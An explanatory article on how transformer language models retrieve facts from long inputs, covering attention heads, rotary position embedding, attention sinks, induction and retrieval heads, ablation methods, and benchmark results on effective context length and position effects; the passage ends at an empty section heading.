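# Long-context retrieval in language models: effective context length, position effects and retrieval heads

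## How a transformer finds a fact in its input

Long-context retrieval is the task of finding a particular fact in a long input and using it in an answer. People depend on it whenever they upload a contract or a financial report to a language model and ask about one detail. Sometimes the model gives a fluent but wrong answer even though the right one is in the document. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) produced a small example of this failure in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. They took a long, unrelated text and inserted a sentence that recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park in sunny weather as the best thing to do in San Francisco. When they asked a version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, what the best thing to do in San Francisco was, it answered that it was to go to the beach.

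In that run, the researchers had caused the failure themselves by disabling a small set of components, the retrieval heads, which carry requested information from the input to the answer. When they disabled randomly chosen components of the same type instead, the model still found the sentence. But they also saw wrong answers from models with nothing disabled, and these are the failures users encounter. Such a failure could have several causes. The model may lack the component that finds the information. It may have the component, but the component may be unable to reach the right page, or may retrieve a similar passage from somewhere else. The rest of the model might even fail to use the right words after they have been retrieved. All of these look like the same wrong answer from outside, so telling them apart takes some knowledge of how a transformer, the type of neural network behind most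 current language models, moves information from one place in its input to another.

### Tokens, layers and attention heads

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the name "Ralph", which is usually one token with a space in front but splits into "R" and "alph" without it. The context window is the largest number of input tokens that a model's developer says it accepts.

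The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions, and a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. Both add their output to the vector at each position rather than replacing it, so that vector is the original token's vector plus everything earlier layers have added there. This running sum is called the residual stream. Whatever one layer adds remains available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

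To choose the next token, the model takes the last position's vector after the final layer and converts it into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A fact 50,000 tokens before the end of the input must therefore reach the last position's residual stream to affect this choice, either directly or through positions in between. Only attention heads can move it there. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) lists 32 layers with 32 heads each for Llama 3.1 8B, a total of 1,024 heads. The heads in one layer run in parallel, and their outputs are added together.

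### Attention arithmetic

From the residual stream $x_j$ at each position, a head computes a query $q_j = W_Q x_j$, a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V x_j$, where the $W$ matrices are fixed after training. At the current position $i$ it compares its query with the key of every position $j$ up to $i$:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{a_{ij}}}{\sum_{\ell \le i} e^{a_{i\ell}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

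Here $d$ is the number of entries in a query. The middle formula, the softmax, turns the scores $a_{ij}$ into positive weights that sum to 1. Take an input of three tokens (a start marker, "sandwich" and "is") and a head at work on the last of them, with $d = 4$ and, for brevity, values of only two entries:

| Token | $q \cdot k$ | Score $a$ | $e^{a}$ | Weight $\alpha$ | Value $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
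| start marker | 6 | 3 | 20.1 | 0.047 | (0.1, 0) |
| "sandwich" | 12 | 6 | 403.4 | 0.950 | (0, 2) |
| "is" | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.002 | (1, 0) |

The weighted sum of the values is about (0.01, 1.90), which is almost entirely the value of "sandwich". The matrix $W_O$ then converts this sum into a vector the size of the residual stream, which the head adds to the stream at the position of "is". The exponential turned a lead of 3 in the score into a twentyfold lead in weight. But the denominator has one term for every token, so each extra token in a longer input slightly reduces the weight of the others.

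Queries and keys determine where the head reads, and Elhage and colleagues call this part the query-key (QK) circuit. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it writes, and they form the output-value (OV) circuit. A head can attend strongly to the relevant text without promoting the answer, so choosing heads by attention weight alone can pick the wrong one. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) illustrates this with a passage that links a person called Yuki to the Eiffel Tower and a question whose answer is "Yuki". One head puts a weight of 0.30 on "Eiffel Tower" but writes nothing that favours the answer, while another puts only 0.08 there and raises the logit of "Yuki".

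The separation also causes odd errors in very small models. Elhage and colleagues found that a single head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay". At "in" or "at", the head attends back to "keep", and what it writes depends only on "keep", so it boosts both "mind" and "bay" in either case.

### The causal mask and rotary position embedding

The sums above run only over positions $j \le i$ because of the causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. When a question follows a document, the question's tokens can attend to the document, but what the model stores at the fact's position cannot depend on the question.

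Apart from the mask, nothing in the scores so far depends on word order. Most current open models supply the order with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, introduced. RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of entries, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Let $R^i$ stand for the rotation at position $i$. Then

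$$(R^i q_i) \cdot (R^j k_j) = q_i \cdot R^{\,j-i} k_j, \qquad g_r = b^{-2(r-1)/d}, \quad r = 1, \dots, d/2$$

where $g_r$ is the angle, in radians per token, by which pair $r$ turns. The first equation holds because undoing a rotation by $i$ steps and then rotating by $j$ steps leaves a rotation by $j-i$. Each vector thus carries its absolute position, while the score depends only on the distance between the two tokens.

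With the original base $b = 10{,}000$, the fastest pair turns by 1 radian per token and the slowest by roughly 1/10,000. If the query and key point the same way and have length 1, one pair contributes $\cos(g_r \times \text{distance})$ to the score. For the fastest pair, this is 0.54 at a distance of one token, −0.99 at three and 0.96 at six, so its contribution changes sharply between neighbouring tokens but is almost the same at six tokens as at zero. The slowest pair still contributes 0.995 at 1,000 tokens and falls to 0.54 only at about 10,000. Developers who want a longer context window usually raise $b$, which slows the rotations. Bayram gives a base of 10,000 for Llama 2, 500,000 for Llama 3.1 and 1,000,000 for Qwen2.5.

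RoPE's rotation alone does not put a distant fact out of reach, though a trained model may still fail to retrieve it. Su and colleagues presented it as an advantage of RoPE that one token's influence on another decays with distance, which would put distant facts at a disadvantage if this were generally true. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) dispute it in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* The decay appears when queries and keys are constant vectors that point the same way, which is uncommon in practice. With random queries and keys, the expected score is zero at every distance, and for any query and any chosen distance there is a key that gives the largest weight exactly there. In Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, they found a few heads that use the fastest-rotating pairs of dimensions to attend to a fixed relative position, such as the previous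 token. Most heads relied on the slowest pairs, which the researchers suspect carry meaning.

### The attention sink

Because the weights must sum to 1, a head always attends to something, but it can still contribute little if most of its weight goes to a token with a tiny value. In the three-token example, if "sandwich" is replaced with a token that does not match the query, the score at that position drops from 6 to 0 and the start marker's weight rises from 0.05 to 0.91. The start marker's value is tiny, so if the other values stay the same, the head's output shrinks from (0.01, 1.90) to about (0.14, 0.09).

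An attention sink is an early token that takes much of a head's attention. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) measured almost 80% of all attention on the first token in a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B. They also describe a head in Gemma 7B that activates when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start marker, which has the smallest value vector. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that the causal mask makes the first token a convenient sink. Every later position can attend to it, but it can't attend to any other token, so its representation doesn't change with the rest of the text. Its key is also small, but according to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), the key points in nearly the same direction as the queries, which is enough to produce a high attention score.

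Softmax attention cannot avoid a sink on at least one kind of task. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, considers a model that must output the average of the preceding tokens' vectors when a trigger token appears and zero everywhere else. In a one-layer softmax model, as the error goes to zero, the weight on the first token must approach 1 at every position without the trigger. Substantial weight on ordinary tokens there would push the output far from zero unless the head mapped those tokens to almost nothing, and then it could not output their average at the trigger. Attention without the sum-to-1 constraint solves the same task with no sink. The task is artificial, and for deeper models the theorem guarantees a sink only in some layer at some position. Barbero and colleagues offer a different but compatible explanation, that sinks keep information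 from mixing too freely in deep networks. When they removed the start marker from Gemma 7B's input, changing one word ("greatest" to "best") disturbed the other tokens' vectors much more than it did with the marker present.

The attention sink can help diagnose a failed retrieval, but it is easy to misread. Heavy attention on the first token usually moves very little information, so Elhage and colleagues scale each weight by the length of the value vector when they plot attention. Wu and colleagues found that when a model invented an answer, its retrieval heads attended mostly to the first token. The model had those heads, and they may have been working properly with no match to act on.

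### Induction heads

The best-understood copying component is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues discovered in models with only two layers. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, the head makes B more likely when A appears again ([A][B] … [A] → [B]). For example, after one mention of "Dolores Park", the head makes "Park" more likely to follow a second "Dolores".

Induction takes two attention heads in different layers, so models with a single layer never develop it. A head in the earlier layer attends to the previous token and writes that token's identity into the current position, so the position of "Park" also records that "Dolores" came before it. The induction head, in a later layer, builds its keys from this information. At the second "Dolores", its query matches the key at "Park", and its OV circuit copies "Park" to the output. If there is no earlier match, the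 induction head attends to the first token. The mechanism also works on repeated sequences of random tokens, so it does not depend on learned associations between words.

The role of induction heads in large models is less certain. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied 34 transformers during training. The heads formed in a narrow window, at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, just as the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Disabling heads in small attention-only models confirmed that induction heads cause most of this ability, but the evidence for the same claim in large models is correlational.

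An induction head relies on a repeated token, but a question about a document often contains no such token or contains the wrong one. Bayram therefore treats retrieval heads, which copy a passage from far back in the input because it answers the question, as related to induction heads but distinct from them, and the two groups need not contain the same heads.

### Ablation and patching

Attention weights show which tokens a head reads, but testing whether the model's answer depends on that head requires an intervention. The bluntest is masking (unrelated to the causal mask), which removes the head's contribution to the residual stream. Zero-ablation sets a component's activity to zero. This is equivalent to masking when the component is a head's whole output, but experimenters can also zero something smaller, such as a few rotary pairs in the head's queries. If accuracy collapses when they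 disable the chosen heads, but not when they disable the same number of random heads, the behaviour depends on the chosen heads.

Bayram points out that even if masking a set of heads impairs retrieval, the set may be incomplete. A head may also contribute to retrieval even if masking it has no effect, because other heads can compensate. Wu and colleagues found that models with only some retrieval heads masked still recovered part of the inserted sentence. Most importantly here, although masking retrieval heads causes a model to invent answers, an intact model that invents an answer may still have them.

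Replacing a head's output with zeros may disrupt later layers for reasons unrelated to the missing information, because those layers learned to work with the head's usual output. Mean-ablation substitutes an average over other inputs, which keeps the later layers closer to the conditions they learned to work with. Gema and colleagues apply it to the query alone, using an average from 50 sample trials. The head still attends to tokens and produces output, but where it attends no longer depends on the question.

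Activation patching replaces part of a model's activity on one input with activity recorded on another. Suppose two copies of a report differ in a single sales figure. A researcher runs the model on both, then repeats the second run with one head's output taken from the first. If the answer switches to the first report's figure, that head's output was enough to carry the figure, at least for this pair of inputs. Researchers can also patch activity from a successful run into a failed one. If this restores the right answer, the later layers could still use the fact, and the fault lies at the patched component or before it.

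## Retrieval tests and effective context length

The items in retrieval tests differ in what they require of a model's attention heads. A model can answer some items by finding a word from the question in the input and copying the text that follows it. For others, it has to choose between near-identical passages, know which city a building is in, or follow a chain of statements across the input. If a model passes one kind of item and fails another at the same length, that difference rules out some explanations of the failure.

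### The needle-in-a-haystack test

Greg Kamradt published the best-known retrieval test, needle-in-a-haystack, in 2023. The sentence about a sandwich in Dolores Park that Wu and colleagues used comes from it. The procedure is short:

1. Take a text that has nothing to do with the question (Kamradt used essays by Paul Graham) and cut it to a chosen length, for example 32,000 tokens. This is the haystack.
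2. Insert the needle at a chosen depth, for example halfway through.
3. Put the question at the end.
4. Check whether the model's answer contains the fact from the needle.
5. Repeat with other lengths and other depths.

The results fill a grid with input length on one axis and depth on the other. Ten lengths and ten depths give 100 cells, each showing whether the model found the needle. An average over the whole grid hides any differences between depths.

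The test is easy because the question and the needle share the words "San Francisco" and "best thing to do", so a head can locate the needle by matching words. The needle also looks nothing like the essays around it. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), a benchmark that tests models on whole novels, lists this as a weakness of the method because it makes the needle easier to retrieve. After locating the needle, the model only has to copy it, which is close to what an induction head does.

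Small changes to the task make even literal copying much harder. *∞BENCH* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, Tsinghua University, 2024) tested four models on three retrieval tasks with inputs of about 120,000 tokens. In the pass key task, the model has to find a random five-digit number that the text announces as the pass key. The test covers 59 evenly spaced depths, with ten different numbers at each. The number task has a ten-digit answer with runs of repeated digits, such as 9998877762. In the key-value task, the whole input is a list of paired random identifiers, and the model has to return the partner of a given one.

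| Model | Pass key (%) | Repeated digits (%) | Key-value pair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 89.0 |
| Claude 2 | 97.8 | 98.1 | 65.4 |
| Kimi-Chat | 98.1 | 95.4 | 53.6 |
| YaRN-Mistral 7B | 92.7 | 56.6 | 0.0 |

YaRN-Mistral, a small open model with an extended context window, retrieved 93% of the pass keys but none of the values in the key-value test. It must have had heads that could copy a number across a 120,000-token input, so its zero on key-value pairs doesn't show that it lacked retrieval heads. From the score alone, we can't tell whether the heads picked the wrong pair or picked the right one but failed to copy a long random string correctly.

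### Similar needles, chains and counts

Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RULER*, turned the needle test into a set of 13 tasks. They generated 500 inputs per task at each of six lengths from 4K to 128K tokens (K stands for thousand), and scored a model by how many of the target strings appeared in its output. Shortened versions of their own examples show the main kinds of item:

| Task | Text in the input | Question | Answer |
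|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-key | number for long-context: 12345; number for large-model: 54321 | number for long-context? | 12345 |
| Multi-value | number for long-context: 12345; number for long-context: 54321 | all numbers for long-context? | 12345, 54321 |
| Multi-query | same as multi-key | numbers for long-context and large-model? | 12345, 54321 |
| Variable tracking | X1 = 12345; Y1 = 54321; X2 = X1; Y2 = Y1; X3 = X2 | which variables equal 12345? | X1, X2, X3 |
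| Common words | aaa bbb ccc aaa ddd eee ccc fff ggg hhh iii iii | most common words? | aaa, ccc, iii |

In multi-key items, every needle has the same form, so an attention head has to select the right needle by matching the single word that differs. Suppose the right needle's attention score is 3 higher than each competitor's, which gives it about 20 times the weight. With one competitor, the right needle gets 95% of the attention that falls on needles. With 20 competitors it gets 50%, and with 1,000 it gets 2%. In the hardest version of the task, the haystack consists entirely of competing needles.

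In a multi-value item, the key matches several places in the context. The model has to read them one after another as it writes and keep track of which values it has already given. In a multi-query item, the model has to look up each key separately, and an answer that omits a value loses part of the score.

Variable tracking requires lookups in sequence. The statement "X3 = X2" does not contain 12345, so it does not match the question directly. The model must first find that X1 holds the value, then use X1 to find X2, and X2 to find X3. Either heads in later layers use the output of earlier heads, as in the two-layer induction mechanism, or the model writes "X1" in its answer and continues the search from there. Hsieh and colleagues make the task harder by adding steps to a chain or chains to the input.

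The counting tasks have no needle at all. In common-word extraction, the number of common words stays fixed while the number of uncommon words grows with the input. For frequent-word extraction, Hsieh and colleagues set how often each word appears with a formula. If the input has $N$ words, the word of rank $k$ appears

$$\frac{k^{-\alpha} N}{\zeta(\alpha)}, \qquad \zeta(\alpha) = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} k^{-\alpha}$$

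times. They make the top-ranked word noise and ask for the three most frequent of the rest. With $\alpha = 2$, the last correct word makes up 3.8% of the input and the first incorrect one 2.4%. A smaller $\alpha$ reduces the ratio between them. A head that averages over many positions can carry information about how common a word is, but no head can copy the answer from a single place.

RULER also includes ordinary question answering. It mixes the paragraph containing the answer with random paragraphs from the same dataset, so that paragraph no longer stands out from the surrounding text. The question may also match the paragraph only loosely.

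### Needles that share no words with the question

In most of RULER's tasks, the question still repeats a word from the evidence. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes this overlap. A sample item in *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) has the needle "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" and the question "Which character has been to Dresden?" The opera house is in Dresden, but the needle doesn't mention the city. Gema and colleagues' example of Yuki and the Eiffel Tower has the same form.

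A head that matches only the token "Dresden" has no match in the needle. For retrieval to work, the model has to connect the building to the city before the head compares its query with the key. Earlier layers can add "Dresden" to the residual stream at the opera house's position, but the causal mask prevents them from using the question, which comes later. Alternatively, the layers that process the question can expand the query to include the city's landmarks. The model then has to output "Yuki" rather than the name of the building.

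Removing matching words has a large effect even on models that do well on other tests. Modarressi and colleagues found that GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading general model at the time, fell from 99.3% on short inputs to 69.7% at 32K tokens. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports scores on both kinds of test for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. It scored 86.4% at 4K and 77.0% at 32K on a RULER question-answering task, but only 36.7% and 17.2% on NoLiMa. So it did far worse at 4K without matching words than at 32K on the RULER task.

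The model fails some of these items because it attends to the wrong places, even though it knows the connection. The method in the same paper, which adjusts RoPE according to the question, raised the model's NoLiMa score at 4K from 36.7% to 56.5%. RoPE directly affects only the attention scores, so if the adjustment changes nothing else, the model must have been able to answer the additional items once its heads attended to better places. At 32K the score rose only to 29.1%, so most of the failures remained.

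A NoLiMa score doesn't show whether a model failed to find the needle or found it and missed its meaning. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) addresses this by requiring the model to cite the supporting needle along with its answer, in inputs of 10,000 to 1 million characters. A correct citation with a wrong answer would suggest that the model located the evidence but couldn't use it. The benchmark also has versions with a second needle that either agrees with common knowledge or contradicts it. The contradictory version should reveal when a model answers from memory.

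### Repeated requests and graphs

*Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026) describes the version of MRCR (multi-round coreference resolution) that OpenAI released. The input is a long conversation in which the user makes the same request several times, and the model has to reproduce one particular reply. For example, a user might ask for a poem about tapirs eight times, with other requests in between, and then ask for the third poem word for word.

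All eight requests match the final question equally well. A head that matches only on content would split its attention evenly, with at most an eighth on each poem, so the model also has to track the order of the requests. It then has to copy the third poem through to its end, even though the other seven are on the same topic and may contain similar lines.

OpenAI's dataset has versions with two, four and eight needles, and researchers score the results in different ways. Arjmandi uses the official score, which measures how similar the model's text is to the correct reply, so an almost perfect copy gets most of the credit. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses only the eight-needle version and requires an exact match.

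GraphWalks, also from OpenAI, gives the model a long list of connections between nodes. In a tiny example, the list might be A→B, A→C, B→D and C→E, and the model has to find all nodes two steps from A, which are D and E. In other items, it has to find every node with an arrow to a given node. The score is F1, the harmonic mean of the proportion of returned nodes that are correct and the proportion of correct nodes that the model returned. In the example, both proportions are one half for the answer "D and F", so it scores 0.5.

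The two-step question requires the same sequence of lookups as variable tracking, except that the search branches. The model has to find both B and C before it can look for D and E, and if it misses B it also misses D. Every line in the list looks like every other line, so any irrelevant line can be confused with the evidence. A model that writes out its reasoning can write down B and C before it looks for the next nodes, so it doesn't have to do the whole search inside its layers before answering.

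### Two rules for effective context length

The effective context length is the longest input at which a model still meets a given standard of accuracy on a given test. Both the test and the standard vary between papers. Hsieh and colleagues hold every model to a fixed threshold of 85.6%, which is Llama 2 7B's average score over all RULER tasks at 4K tokens. Modarressi and colleagues require each model to reach 85% of its own base score, which they measure on inputs of 250 to 1,000 tokens. The similarity of the two percentages is a coincidence, since the first is an absolute score and the second is a fraction of each model's base score.

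Llama 3.1 8B, which has a 128K-token context window, has scores on both tests. The NoLiMa scores come from the results table that Modarressi and colleagues published on Hugging Face.

| Input length | 1K | 2K | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER (%) | – | – | 95.5 | 93.8 | 91.6 | 87.4 | 84.7 | 77.0 |
| NoLiMa (%) | 65.7 | 54.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.6 | 14.2 | – | – |

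On RULER, the model scores above the 85.6% threshold at 32K and below it at 64K, so its effective context length is 32K. On NoLiMa, its base score of 76.7% sets the threshold at 65.2%. It scores half a point above that at 1K and falls below it at 2K, so its effective context length is 1K, 32 times shorter than on RULER.

Swapping the two benchmarks' rules shows how much of this difference comes from the threshold. If the model has to keep 85% of its own 4K score on RULER, the threshold drops to 81.2% and the model's effective length doubles to 64K. Under RULER's fixed 85.6% threshold, it has no effective length on NoLiMa because even its base score is too low.

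| Threshold | RULER scores | NoLiMa scores |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 85.6% | 32K | none |
| 85% of the model's own short-input score | 64K | 1K |

A model's result under the fixed rule depends on both its general ability and its resistance to length. LWM 7B, which has a claimed window of 1 million tokens, scores only 82.3% on RULER at 4K, so it falls below the fixed threshold before length has had much effect. Under the relative rule, its effective length would be 16K. The fixed threshold is more useful to someone who needs correct answers, because a weak model still makes many errors even if its score declines slowly. The relative rule is better for explaining how length affects a model, because it removes most of the errors that the model would make regardless of length.

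Both rules give only approximate lengths, because both tests double the input length from one measurement to the next and a tiny difference in score can decide which length counts. On RULER, a version of Llama 3 70B that GradientAI extended to 1 million tokens scored 85.4% at 32K, 0.2 points below the threshold, so its effective length is 16K instead of 32K.

### RULER's results in 2024

When Hsieh and colleagues tested 17 models in 2024, nearly all had almost perfect scores on the plain needle test. Every model had a claimed context window of at least 32K tokens, but only ten stayed above the threshold at 32K. A selection shows how little the claimed window predicts:

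| Model | Claimed window | Effective length | 4K (%) | 32K (%) | 128K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1M | >128K | 96.7 | 95.9 | 94.4 |
| GPT-4 | 128K | 64K | 96.6 | 93.2 | 81.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128K | 64K | 96.5 | 94.8 | 66.6 |
| GLM4 9B | 1M | 64K | 94.7 | 89.9 | 83.1 |
| Qwen2 72B | 128K | 32K | 96.9 | 94.1 | 53.7 |
| Yi 34B | 200K | 32K | 93.3 | 87.5 | 77.3 |
| Mistral v0.2 7B | 32K | 16K | 93.6 | 75.4 | 13.8 |
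| DBRX | 32K | 8K | 95.1 | 63.1 | 0.0 |
| LWM 7B | 1M | <4K | 82.3 | 69.1 | 65.0 |

Model size helped. Among three Yi models with the same training data and training length, the one with 34 billion parameters declined less than the one with 6 billion. Training on longer inputs usually helped too, but at 256K tokens, a version of LWM trained on inputs of up to 1 million tokens did worse than one trained on up to 512K. RWKV and Mamba, which are not transformers, scored far below Llama 2 7B even at lengths up to 4K.

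The researchers also examined Yi-34B's wrong answers at lengths up to 256K tokens. These are more informative than the scores because they show that the model failed in different ways on different tasks. When the haystack consisted entirely of competing needles, accuracy fell by about 40 points at 256K, and the model often returned a value from close to the right needle, which suggests that it found roughly the right region but not the exact key. When it had to list all the values for one key, it often repeated a value it had already given. Raising the number of keys in a multi-query item from one to eight lowered accuracy by about 15 points. When the needle was a random 32-digit identifier, the model sometimes returned only part of it on inputs above 128K.

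Other errors involved copying from the wrong place. The prompt for the common-words task begins with a solved example. At 128K, over 80% of Yi's outputs were strings copied from this example, which never happened on short inputs. Without the example, the model copied the beginning of the input, probably because of the attention sink. In variable tracking, Yi returned nothing or named variables from another chain.

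On question answering, Yi's accuracy approached its accuracy without any documents, and its answers sometimes matched those it gave without them. In the common-words task, Mistral 7B similarly returned "the", "an" and "a", which are common in English, without counting the words in the input. In these cases the models seem to have answered from what they learned in training. Their attention heads may have failed to locate the evidence, or they may have located it and later layers still produced another answer. Hsieh and colleagues studied only the outputs, so they could not tell which happened.

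The RULER paper acknowledges other limits. It reports one score per length rather than per depth, tests few prompt variations, and could not check whether tasks such as variable tracking predict performance on real documents.

### Current models

ATLAS, a May 2026 benchmark by Huang and colleagues at Meituan and Fudan University, replaced RULER's counting tasks because leading models had reached the maximum score on them. It compares 26 models at eight context lengths from 8K to 1M tokens. Its "foundational score" is the average of a model's results on eight-needle MRCR for retrieval, GraphWalks for reasoning and the newer OOLong-Synth for gathering scattered facts.

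For each task, they average accuracy over a range of lengths $\ell_0, \dots, \ell_n$, with accuracy $s(\ell_i)$ at each:

$$\frac{1}{\ell_n - \ell_0} \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} (\ell_{i+1} - \ell_i)\,\frac{s(\ell_i) + s(\ell_{i+1})}{2}$$

This average is the area under the curve of accuracy against length, divided by the width of the range. Each length is twice the one before, so the longest inputs count the most. In the average from 8K to 1M, the results at 512K and 1M together make up 63% of the weight, and the result at 8K makes up 0.4%.

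| Model and reasoning setting | Foundational score, 8K–128K | Foundational score, 8K–1M |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (extra high) | 89.4 | 78.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (maximum) | 89.0 | 77.2 |
| GPT-5.2 (extra high) | 88.0 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (high) | 86.4 | 66.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B (reasoning) | 85.3 | 55.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (maximum) | 82.5 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B (no reasoning) | 70.9 | 50.9 |
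| GLM-5 (reasoning) | 64.5 | 35.3 |
| GLM-5 (no reasoning) | 48.5 | 31.1 |

The five highest-scoring models in the table are within about four points of each other on inputs up to 128K tokens, but more than 20 points apart on inputs up to 1M. On the retrieval task alone, GPT-5.2's average falls from 88.2 to 47.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 85.0 to 49.7. The averages up to 1M still include the easier inputs below 128K. Without them, GPT-5.2 averages about 42 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 45. So on inputs of several hundred thousand tokens, both models usually failed to return an exact match when they had to choose among eight replies to the same request.

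The reasoning setting can affect scores as much as the choice of model. Reasoning adds about 16 points for GLM-5 and about 14 for Qwen3.5 at lengths up to 128K, but only about 4 and 5 points over the longer range. Kimi K2.5 gains only 2 points even on the shorter range. Models with reasoning also lost a smaller share of their score on ATLAS as a whole as inputs grew longer. Huang and colleagues note that this is a correlation, and reasoning models may also differ in their training.

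Huang and colleagues do not set a threshold for effective context length, but NoLiMa's relative rule, which allows a 15% loss from a model's score on short inputs, can be roughly applied to their results. Claude Opus 4.5's combined ATLAS score fell from 66.4 at 128K to 54.4 at 256K, a loss of 18%. This exceeds the limit even with the 128K score as the baseline, so the model's effective length on this mixture of tasks is no more than 128K. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash declined much more gradually, by 5 to 15 points between 128K and 1M.

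Some of the sudden drops come from truncation rather than a failure to retrieve. If an input is longer than a model's context window, Huang and colleagues cut out the middle and score the model on what remains. This can remove the evidence, in which case a low score cannot be used to assess the model's retrieval heads. Arjmandi removed the middle three-quarters of each input in BABILong, a test that hides short reasoning problems in the text of books, and found that the facts needed for the answer survived in fewer than 1% of cases.

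Retrieval scores also only partly predict how well models work with real documents. Across the 26 models, foundational scores up to 128K account for 61% of the variance in scores on application tasks, which include question answering, code and long conversations. Kimi K2.6 scored only 35.6 on retrieval over that range. It ranked 18th on the foundational tasks but sixth on the applications, mostly because it did well at code and at learning from examples in the prompt.

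Developers publish their own long-context scores, but these are hard to compare. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Long Context* (2025) reports that Google tested Gemini 2.0 on an internal version of MRCR that outside researchers could not use. Meta reported a needle test for Llama 4 Scout, which has a claimed window of 10 million tokens, but did not specify which version of the test it used. OpenAI used its own MRCR and GraphWalks tests for GPT-4.1.

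GraphWalks results from 2026 have similar problems. On LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k*, a leaderboard for inputs above 128K tokens, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview leads with 0.80. The developers reported all seven scores on the page, and nobody has verified them. Arjmandi's independent test in August 2026 used 50 long inputs of up to 200K tokens and allowed at most 4,096 tokens of output. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 0.70, GPT-5.5 scored 0.67 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.58. His other full-length measurement for Haiku was 0.54, so a gap of three or four points between models may be chance with so few inputs.

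## How accuracy depends on where the fact stands

An effective context length is an average over depths, or positions in the input, so it can hide large differences between them. In the best-known measurement of these differences, *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) moved the same fact through the input and found that accuracy was usually highest when the fact was near the start or the end. Such scores form a U-shaped curve when plotted against depth.

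### Twenty passages and one answer

Liu and colleagues used 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, such as who won the first Nobel Prize in physics. They put each question after 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which contained the answer, and varied the position of that passage. The others were the passages without the answer that a search system ranked as most relevant, so they were often on a related topic. A response counted as correct if it contained any of the accepted answers.

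They also measured two baselines. In the closed-book condition the model sees no passages and answers from memory, and in the oracle condition it sees only the passage that contains the answer. The scores below are for 20 passages, or roughly 3,000 tokens.

| Model | Closed-book (%) | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Oracle (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 88.3 |
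| Claude 1.3 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 76.1 |
| LongChat 13B | 35.0 | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 83.4 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5 | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 81.9 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell by almost 19 points when the right passage moved from first to fifth place, and by 22 points when it moved from first to tenth. With the passage in tenth or fifteenth place, the model did worse than it did closed-book, with no passages at all. With 30 passages, a version of the model with a 16K window scored below its closed-book result at all five inner positions tested. The prompt told models to use only the search results, which may have kept GPT-3.5-Turbo from giving answers it knew. Because the model could answer some questions without any passages, its 53.8% accuracy at tenth place may include answers from memory, so that figure isn't necessarily its retrieval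 rate.

The other three curves look less like a U. Accuracy varies by less than five points for Claude 1.3 and MPT, and LongChat is much more accurate at the first position than in the middle but only slightly more accurate at the last. With only ten passages, GPT-3.5-Turbo is also little more accurate at the end (62.4%) than in the middle (61.2%).

A larger context window did not help on the 20-passage inputs, where the 4K and 16K versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo scored within 0.3 points of each other at every position. GPT-4 scored higher on a sample of 500 questions, but its accuracy varied with position in the same way.

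Liu and colleagues checked whether the choice or order of the passages had produced the effect. When they replaced the related passages with random ones, which made the right passage easy to spot, accuracy rose but still depended on position. Search results usually come with the best first, so a model might have learned to favor the first passage. To test this, they shuffled the wrong passages and told the models that the order was random. This slightly reduced the advantage of the first position, but accuracy still followed a U-shaped curve.

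### Exact lookup and the place of the question

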